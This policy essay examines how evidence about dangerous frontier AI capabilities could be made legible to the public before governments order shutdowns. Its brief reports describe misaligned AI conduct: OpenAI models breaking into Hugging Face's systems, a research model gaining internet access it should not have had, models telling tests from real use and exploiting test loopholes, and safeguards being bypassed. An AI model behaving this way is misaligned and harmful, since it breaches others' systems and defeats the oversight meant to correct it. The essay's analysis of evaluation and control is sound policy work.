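# Making dangerous AI capabilities legible to the public before emergency measures are taken

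## What does it mean for an AI danger to be legible to the public?

A danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is legible to the public to the extent that non-experts can judge the evidence for it. More exactly, a claim about danger is legible when a non-expert can tell what the claim is, why it matters and what would show it false. The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, together with a few outside evaluators and government institutes, hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those systems are. Governments and companies are preparing drastic responses, including powers to order a shutdown, but the people who would be harmed by such a measure, or by its absence, mostly cannot judge the evidence behind it.

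Events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show the difficulty. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and that it was pausing some of its work, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's increased concern to the early evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The news reached a general audience the same day through ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) in Time magazine. OpenAI announced its conclusion on 1 September. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model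 can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Most adults could understand that sentence, but hardly any could tell whether it is true. They would need to know how many systems count as "many", who chose them, and how good their defences were. Someone who suspects OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to make its model look impressive has the same announcement to go on as someone who suspects it of playing the danger down.

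### How experts decide that a model is dangerous

Astra is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system on huge quantities of data, and its abilities emerge during training rather than being written in line by line. *AI governance challenges*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, describes these models as "grown, not built". Researchers can find out what a model can do only by testing it or watching it in use.

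A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm, by helping a malicious person or by acting on its own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens some obstacle on a credible route to harm. In the primer's account, a novice, a criminal gang and a state start with different resources, such as money, expertise, laboratories or accomplices, and the AI supplies some of what they lack. The same model can therefore be nearly harmless in one person's hands and very dangerous in another's, so the question "is this model dangerous?" may have no single answer.

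Three dangers dominate the discussion, and the evidence for them differs in kind. In biology, the worry is that a model could help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, where models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying it out, but newspapers could use them to support opposite headlines. Cyberattacks have no such physical bottleneck, because models work directly in the environment they would be attacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish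 alone had been doubling every few months.

Loss of control is the least familiar of the dangers. It occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, judged from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. CSIS treats the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an early example of loss of control. The report uses a stricter definition, under which nobody has control and there is no clear path to regaining it. A citizen who hears experts disagree about whether loss of control has begun may therefore be hearing a disagreement about its definition.

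Developers and outside assessors run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on the method, paired these with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A model that breaks into a test network can break into similar networks, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers didn't draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) rated it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time would miss important routes to harm or underestimate what a model could do. More recently, Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

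The phrase "cannot rule out" turns up often. In 2025, for example, several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Specialists understand the phrase as describing a gap in the evidence, but other people could take it as an admission or as a lawyer's caution.

The last piece is the capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI names one such level "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks, and Astra was the first model it placed there. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank that calls these levels "tripwires", said that companies and others set them by making educated guesses and then refining them. An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold therefore combines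 a finding about the model with a choice about where to set the threshold, and a person could accept the finding but disagree with the choice.

### Visible, salient, legible, verifiable

Publishing more of this material would not by itself make the danger legible. Information is visible when anyone can find it. It is salient when people notice it and keep it in mind. Neither requires that they understand it, or that they could catch an error in it. A claim is verifiable when someone can check it without having to trust the party making it. (The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" for a state's efforts to make society readable to its officials; here the direction is reversed, and citizens are the ones trying to read.)

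Benchmark scores, the marks that models get on standard tests, are visible but mostly illegible. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Whether that is a lot depends on what a skilled person would have found and whether attackers could use the flaws, neither of which can be learned from the score. Even specialists can struggle to interpret test results. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether its model o1-preview met the company's definition of "high risk", and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Longer reports are not necessarily easier to understand. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, the chapter on dangerous capabilities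 starts on page 71, after sections with titles such as "Metagaming in Training" and "CoT Controllability".

By contrast, when the heads of the leading AI companies spoke in September 2026 about how dangerous their technology was and called for a pause, a great many people heard them, but almost none could check their claims. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. This position is defensible, since people with bad motives can still be right, but it gives the public no way to tell how large the danger is or whether a pause is a proportionate response.

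When a break-in happens at another company, the victim has its own records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events after the July intrusion, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI alone to know that it happened. The event was therefore visible and partly verifiable, but outsiders have a much harder time establishing what happened inside OpenAI's training runs beforehand.

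Some AI events have been easy for the public to understand. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* applies the phrase "legible events" to the public launch of ChatGPT and to move 37, a surprising and original move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Anyone who doubted what ChatGPT could do was able to type in a question and see. The public can't check dangerous capabilities this way, because no responsible company will invite people to try using a model to hack into hospitals.

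Someone else therefore has to do the checking. The leading proposal is to embed evaluators in AI companies, as outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets out what would make this arrangement credible. No frontier company should own the evaluators, and their pay should not depend on their findings. They should see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see. They should publish their findings and evidence, and the company should be able to redact material only for a limited time and on narrow grounds such as security, intellectual property and privacy.

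In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' statements about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An embedded evaluator can do little with a claim like "we are managing this risk responsibly". Cotra therefore thinks the world needs concrete evidence before it needs more checking, and asks evaluators for "evidence transparency", which means publishing the evidence behind a judgement of risk so that outsiders can form their own. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they would no longer have to rely on its judgement on hard scientific questions.

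Cotra seems right about the order of things. A claim is neither legible nor verifiable if it names no observation that would count against it. But the readers Cotra has in mind are mainly scientists outside the companies, and evidence they can weigh may be as opaque to a bus driver as the system card is. Evidence transparency therefore makes the danger only partly legible to the public, and someone still has to explain the evidence in terms most people can understand.

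### From signal to measure

That distance matters because emergency measures (fast, coercive and costly responses, such as an ordered shutdown of a model or a halt to training) come at the end of a chain:

signal → expert recognition → public recognition → consent → measure

The signal is a test result or an incident. Experts come to agree that it indicates a real danger, and later most of the public does too. The public then accepts or rejects a measure, directly or through representatives, and the measure takes effect if they accept it.

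The process can fail at any step. A company can keep the signal to itself. In 2025, Transformer warned that a model able to generate bioweapons could go on sale without the public or politicians knowing. Experts may have no settled method for interpreting the signal, a problem Cotra raises about loss of control. People may also recognize the danger without acting on it. *Risk awareness moments*, an essay on the points at which people become seriously concerned about AI risk, notes that even concern among influential people is not sufficient, because countries may fail to strike a deal that would benefit them all. Some actors can skip steps. A company can slow its own training without waiting for anyone's consent, as OpenAI did in August, but a government that orders other people's systems shut down does not have the same freedom.

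Even an unbroken chain can be too slow. Recognition lag is the time between experts recognising a danger and most of the public recognising it. Call it R. Let D be the decision time, from public recognition to the day the measure takes effect, and let T be the time from expert recognition to serious harm. Consent can come before the harm only if

R + D < T

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can break into hospital networks unaided, and expects criminals to have an equally able model in ten months. (The numbers here are invented.) If the public takes seven months to accept the finding and the legislature takes five more to act, the measure comes two months too late. Suppose also that legible evidence would cut the public's seven months to three, and that a law passed in advance would cut the legislature's five months to one. The evaluator's ten months is a guess, so assume the harm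 is equally likely to come after six, ten or eighteen months.

| | R | D | R + D | In time if harm comes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 7 | 5 | 12 | 18 months only |
| Legible evidence | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 or 18 months |
| Law passed in advance | 7 | 1 | 8 | 10 or 18 months |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6, 10 or 18 months |

Either change raises the chance of acting in time from one in three to two in three, and both together make it certain. Real cases will be less tidy. Experts know least about T, which may be very small. *Risk awareness moments* allows for a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in AI abilities that arrives before the public can change its mind. In that case, no improvement in explanation would be quick enough. Slowing development lengthens T, which leaves more time for everything else.

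### The evidence dilemma

The inequality covers only speed, and a false alarm can pass down the chain as fast as a true one. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or unnecessary rules if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

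In the hospital example, the evaluators might reasonably want five more months of testing before they announce anything. If harm is ten months away, that leaves five months, and of the four arrangements in the table, only the one with both changes fits in that time. If harm is six months away, none of them does. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, calls for a council on AI risks that would give the White House a weekly assessment. It argues that the time to prevent the worst outcomes, if they can be prevented, will necessarily come before the evidence does.

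If the public cannot have proof of a danger before consenting to an emergency measure, it will have to decide on partial evidence, as the experts do. Making the danger legible then has to include showing the weakness of the evidence as well as its alarming parts. People who have seen only the alarming parts have not agreed to take a gamble, because they don't know the measure is one.

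## Which emergency measures are on the table, and what evidence would trigger them?

The US government has already cut off users' access to frontier models under existing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls.

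The evidence for the controls was a single report. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model would identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. Readers had to rely on the company subject to the controls for this description, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the department was prudent or heavy-handed.

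Lawmakers, a governor and Anthropic itself have since proposed rules for such decisions. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### The American proposals

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. They include giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" and requiring companies to have verified procedures for carrying one out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom vetoed a similar "kill switch" in 2024 but revived the idea this September (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra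 Pledges January Action*, 2026).

California would also take the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown, which deals with an existing model, a cap would limit how a company may build its next one. The evidence for imposing a cap would presumably be how much of the research AI is doing and how fast its abilities are growing, both of which a company knows far better than anyone outside it.

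Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act in Congress. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the Act as the strongest federal proposal. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. As a federal counterpart to California's cap, it would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Secretary could issue emergency halting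 orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues count two other serious bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before any release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent assessors and let the government block models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte led the original version (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) but has not formally joined the new one.

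The House also has a narrower bill, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, "including a loss of control", as Roll Call put it. A company would risk fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The bill is not among the three that Hashim and colleagues were treating as serious contenders in December.

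The details of the Senate bill are less clear. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but four days later there was still no public text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters interviews with aides and others close to the talks, reported that developers would have a duty to design against catastrophic risks and that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. Negotiators were still arguing over how much power to give the government. In mid-October, The News International was still describing a draft.

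Anthropic's proposal is the most exact. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge.

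| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | With what review | What the public is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state | An "emergency"; independent tests at every stage | Unclear from the governor's list | Companies report more incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger"; tests by government evaluators | The sponsors promise "due process" | More transparency and incident reports from companies |
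| Lieu–Moran bill | Homeland Security | Emergencies that its cybersecurity agency would define | Unclear | Unclear |
| Senate draft | The government; no agency settled | A judgement that the model is unsafe; who tests is in dispute | The company can go to federal court | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, DC | Imminent risk above a fixed size; Commerce makes its own case | The judge rules before any block | Court records, unless sealed |

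The right-hand column is the weakest. The proposals that address disclosure mostly require companies to report. Neither Newsom's list nor the SAFE AI announcement requires the official who orders a shutdown to publish the reasons. Anthropic's draft has an advantage here because it goes through a court, and federal cases normally leave a public record, although a judge could seal the sensitive parts. The same draft would override some state laws on public disclosure.

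### China's four phases

China is extending an existing emergency system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Officials have used them for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a standards committee issued guidance that applies the four phases to generative AI and defines four levels of severity.

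These rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add capability thresholds. Each frontier developer would announce in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and what it will do if that happens. Developers would write this policy in the prevention phase and run the tests in the monitoring phase. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on a model's further development or release.

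The public would not necessarily learn much from the proposal. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing the evaluations.

### One case under each trigger

The hospital example from the previous section shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model broke into 12 of 20 replica hospital networks without help. The developer plans to release it in three weeks, with safeguards that should make it refuse such requests. The evaluator got past the safeguards in 2 of 100 attempts. Nobody has been hurt. (All of these details are invented.)

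A cyberattack is a qualifying source of risk under Anthropic's draft, and one that disabled a hospital could plausibly injure more than 50 people. Judges could disagree about whether the risk is imminent or speculative, because the model is three weeks from release, and a criminal would then still have to beat the safeguards and pick a target.

As reported, the trigger also sets a size for the harm but no minimum probability. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a near-certainty of 100 deaths both come to about 100 expected deaths, but it is unclear whether a 1% chance, or even a one-in-a-million chance, would count as a "risk of more than 50". The judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be.

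The SAFE AI Act's phrase "serious and immediate danger" raises the same question of whether three weeks away counts as "immediate". This might hardly matter once the whole Act was in force, because the Commerce Secretary could block the release under the ordinary safety standards. But during the first 18 months the emergency power might be the only one available, and the decision would then depend on how "immediate" is interpreted.

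The word "emergency" in California's wording could cover a bad test result or require an actual incident. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, describes both the Californian and the SAFE AI wording as "standards of judgment, not measurements". That description seems right, at least for the published summaries.

The Lieu–Moran bill would probably not apply to this case. The model did what its testers asked, so nobody lost control of it, and the federal cybersecurity agency would have to decide whether a test result can count as an emergency. If the model had left the replica network and entered a real hospital's, CSIS would probably count that as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues would not if the operators could still switch the model off, so the agency's power to act would depend on which definition it chose.

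Other proposals would cover the case more easily. The Senate draft would require only that officials judge the model unsafe. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to get approval before release, so the regulator could withhold approval without anyone declaring an emergency.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its original July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer could rely on that exclusion if its model gave advice about a pathogen, but the exclusion would help much less here, where the model itself breaks in.

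Under a capability threshold of the kind Zhang and colleagues propose, the developer might have promised not to release any model that can break into a hospital-grade network unaided. The test result would then be enough to rule out release. The developer would still have to use judgement, but earlier, when choosing the threshold and the tests. Citizens could read the promise before anything went wrong and object if they thought it too lax.

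"Imminent" and "immediate", by contrast, refer to the time left before serious harm, which is T in the earlier inequality and the quantity experts know least about. Triggers that use these words also leave little time to act. If a court took "imminent" to mean within 30 days, and an evaluator used the full 72 hours to report, the Commerce Department and the judge would have at most 27 days to prepare, argue and decide the case. A capability trigger depends on something evaluators can at least test, and it can apply months earlier. Its weakness is that it can cause false alarms, since a model that is able to break into hospitals may never do so.

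### Objections to the powers

Some safety advocates think Anthropic set the bar for blocking a model far too high. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the judge would not also have to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The complaint is fair, although the government would have to prove a grave risk before the judge weighed these harms.

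The evidence reaching the judge could also be poor. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic calls the policies "sensible" and has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. It also has reason to want a judge involved, because the June export controls led it to cut off all users of two of its models for almost three weeks. Hashim grants that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, and quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

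A judge can check an official's decision after it takes effect. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block a release and the company challenge the decision in court afterwards. In the hospital case, if the block held while the court considered the challenge, a mistaken block would cost the developer some weeks of sales. Under Anthropic's draft, the release could go ahead if the court was slow, and patients would be harmed if that was a mistake. For harms of this size, blocking first looks better, provided the court acts quickly and the government has to show its evidence.

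Some opponents fear that shutdown powers would end open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters ("weights") for anyone to download and run. A shutdown order to the developer would not affect copies on other people's computers, so if the law required every powerful model to have a working kill switch, developers could comply only by keeping the weights private. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a related objection to the 2024 California bill in Fortune magazine, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might switch off.

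The final version of that bill limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. This protects open-weight developers but leaves no way to use the power against a dangerous model once its weights are public. The Lieu–Moran bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency decide which models to cover. The dilemma seems hard to escape, because the only effective time to intervene on an open-weight model is before release, when there may be no incident to cite and the case for intervening rests entirely on tests. People who value open models have good reason to ask for strong evidence at that stage, since blocking a model by mistake would deprive everyone of it, and a mistaken release could not be undone.

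### What companies have done on their own judgement

The companies have acted while these proposals are pending. OpenAI went further than its August slowdown by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributes the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access. Under the changes it describes, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

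A non-expert can follow most of this account. A model got access it should not have had, and OpenAI stopped work and tightened its controls. The 35-second figure is testable, though only from inside the company. The account is much less help in judging whether eleven days was long enough, because OpenAI decided both when the danger called for a pause and when the pause could end.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

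A cautious company should act before an incident, but doing so gives the public less to check. Outsiders can ask whether OpenAI has closed a particular gap in its containment, but "better security and alignment" has no obvious endpoint, and a sceptic could attribute the delay to publicity or ordinary scheduling.

The six-week delay may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much either. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

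## Does drastic action need the public's informed consent?

Unlike a company that delays its own model, a government that shuts down someone else's is using force, and many people think it needs the public's informed consent. The case for that view has four premises:

1. Emergency measures coerce people, and impose costs on people who did not choose them.
2. A government may coerce people in this way only if they have authorised it.
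3. Their authorisation counts only if they can assess the reasons for the measure.
4. At present they cannot assess the reasons for emergency measures against AI.

If all four are true, governments currently lack the authority to take such measures, however great the danger. That could change if companies and governments made the reasons easier to assess.

### Who pays for a shutdown

The June export controls left every user of two models without access for almost three weeks. An order to halt training directly coerces only one company, but it also affects the public by delaying whatever good the model would have done. An essay in New Humanist's Winter 2025 edition mentions cures for diseases, longer lives and faster progress on clean energy as possible benefits of superintelligence.

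Letting the company carry on also exposes people to risks they did not choose. The same essay reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. If that is roughly right, the leading companies are imposing a risk on everyone that hardly anyone outside them has authorised. Anyone who demands consent for a shutdown should therefore also ask who consented to the training. One could argue that state coercion needs more justification than private risk-taking, since people endanger each other all the time, for example by driving. But drivers follow rules that legislatures passed. Coercion may still need more justification, but letting the company continue while waiting for consent is not a neutral choice.

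### Acting first and answering afterwards

John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that rulers may sometimes act without authorisation. Legislators cannot foresee everything, he wrote, so the executive needs discretion until the legislature can meet. If a house is on fire, for example, someone may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the fire spreading. Locke called this discretion "prerogative", and held that rulers may use it for the good of society where the law is silent, and sometimes even against the law.

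An official could defend an improvised shutdown in the same way, but Locke also says that rulers hold their power in trust and that the people can limit prerogative by passing laws. On who decides whether a ruler has broken that trust, he writes that "The people shall be judge". The public must therefore still judge the use of prerogative, even if only afterwards. In Locke's example, the neighbours can see the house burning and can decide the next morning whether the demolition was necessary. When the evidence of danger is a test result in a company's files, the public cannot judge the shutdown even afterwards unless someone shows them that evidence.

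Abraham Lincoln came close to Locke's model in 1861. Bunk's *The Making of Emergencies* recounts that, while Congress was out of session, Lincoln blockaded the southern coast, enlarged the army and navy, and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. He later told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to an apparent popular demand. Congress approved the military measures that summer but did not pass a law on habeas corpus until 1863. Congress and the public could at least see that a war had begun.

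In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), Nomi Claire Lazar goes further than Locke in keeping emergency power answerable. Lazar rejects the idea, associated with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, that ordinary norms stop applying in an emergency. Governments routinely limit rights to keep order, for instance by imprisoning criminals. The urgency and scale of an emergency change the balance between rights and order, but rights keep their force and leaders answer to the same standards.

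Lazar calls a threat urgent if it is too pressing to wait for the normal, years-long process of making law. A threat can stay urgent for a long time, as cancer can, but the longer it continues, the more chance a legislature has to pass a considered law. Lazar therefore favours time limits on emergency powers. The same reasoning applies to AI. In June the Commerce Department could say it had no time to wait for Congress. Congress has since had almost six months, so a second improvised order would be harder to justify.

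### How much do people need to understand?

In *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public*, both from the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that it was hopeless to expect citizens to understand the questions that governments decide, because modern life was too complex and people were too busy and too easy to manipulate. He preferred to leave the substance to experts. The public could back or oppose the people in charge and insist on fair procedures. On this view, the public's consent would not be real if it depended on ordinary citizens interpreting capability evaluations.

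Much of ordinary life works as Lippmann recommended. Patients take medicines without reading the trials because they trust a regulator to have read them. AI hardly has such a regulator, so leaving it to experts would, for now, largely mean letting the companies decide. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) describes the federal AI testing centre's regime as secret and voluntary. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

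The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann that experts become an oligarchy if the public cannot inform them of its needs. The person wearing a shoe, he argued, knows that it pinches, even if only the shoemaker knows how to mend it. In Dewey's view, citizens have to be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on common concerns, but they do not have to carry out the investigations.

In the invented hospital case, only experts can establish how often the model breaks into replica networks and how often its safeguards fail. But whether to give up a useful model to avoid that risk depends on how much people value the model and how much they fear a disabled hospital, and engineers have no special authority on either.

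Dewey's division of labour works less well when the experts disagree about the facts. In a 2023 survey reported by New Humanist, AI experts gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the risk of extinction at 10% within 30 years without strong regulation, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun considered doom less likely than an asteroid strike. Citizens cannot work out what "the findings" mean for them until they have a way to decide which experts to believe. They still need to understand what the experts claim, how far they agree and what is at stake, but they can leave the checking to others who are independent.

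Even experts who agree with each other and are right may lack the authority to give orders. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, a category that excludes, for instance, crazy or vicious views. People must be able to accept the justification given the reasonable views they hold, but they need not have actually agreed to it.

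The claim that Anthropic's engineers know best would fail this test, because a reasonable person could distrust anyone with shares in the company. A rule under which assessors with no stake run published tests, and a court can review the result, is more likely to pass. People who think the danger is exaggerated and people who are frightened of it could both accept the rule in advance, because each group would expect the tests to confirm its view. The test's weakness is the word "qualified", since a government could make almost any measure pass by dismissing everyone sceptical of AI danger as unreasonable.

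Estlund also allows that authority can sometimes bind people who refuse to consent. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so the order binds even without consent. A shutdown order might bind an unwilling company in the same way, but the passenger, like Locke's neighbours, can see the emergency, and the company may not.

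### Can people assess the reasons now?

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want more care. This gives governments a general mandate for caution, but they can't tell from it whether people would accept losing a particular model for a particular reason. Wiblin also concedes that the issue is not yet extremely important to these majorities.

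The public may also be finding it harder to see the reasons for drastic action. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht notes that the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models and plans to classify which models count as frontier. Leicht expects that once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies will argue that only they know enough to act on it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Whoever is at fault, a government that withholds the evidence can hardly use the public's ignorance as a reason not to consult people.

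### Whether measures last without understanding

Consent also has a practical justification that does not depend on any theory of authority. People may disobey a measure they do not understand, a later government may reverse it, and other countries may doubt the reasons for it. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

COVID-19 is the obvious comparison for public disobedience, and compliance then tended to be higher where people trusted their government. But trust is different from understanding, and an AI shutdown would require much less from the public than a lockdown did. If one company runs a model on its own computers, only that company has to obey. The concern about disobedience is stronger for open-weight models, where the cooperation of thousands of people with copies might matter.

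The reversal of the June export controls is weak evidence, because the public seems to have had little to do with it. By Leicht's account, officials accepted Fable 5's release after Anthropic explained and demonstrated the software that makes it refuse dangerous requests. California's 2024 bill is stronger evidence, because it was vetoed despite apparently broad support. New Humanist reports that four in five Americans supported the bill and that industry lobbying helped defeat it. Nobody knows whether better-informed support would have saved it.

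The evidence that people abroad would doubt American warnings about AI is mostly inferred from doubt in the United States. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a campaign that portrayed such warnings as a paid influence operation, perhaps run for the big technology companies. Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups promoted this story, which gained influence with several politicians and the White House. If American politicians can believe this of American researchers, Chinese officials could easily take an American proposal for a joint halt as a commercial trick. The practical case for seeking informed consent is therefore strongest for long or international measures, which need many people's cooperation, and weakest for a brief shutdown of one company's model.

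### Is it dangerous to involve the public?

Some critics worry about what a frightened public would allow. According to an essay in New Humanist, "panics fade, but laws linger", and in a future panic AI experts could dismiss public input, judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries.

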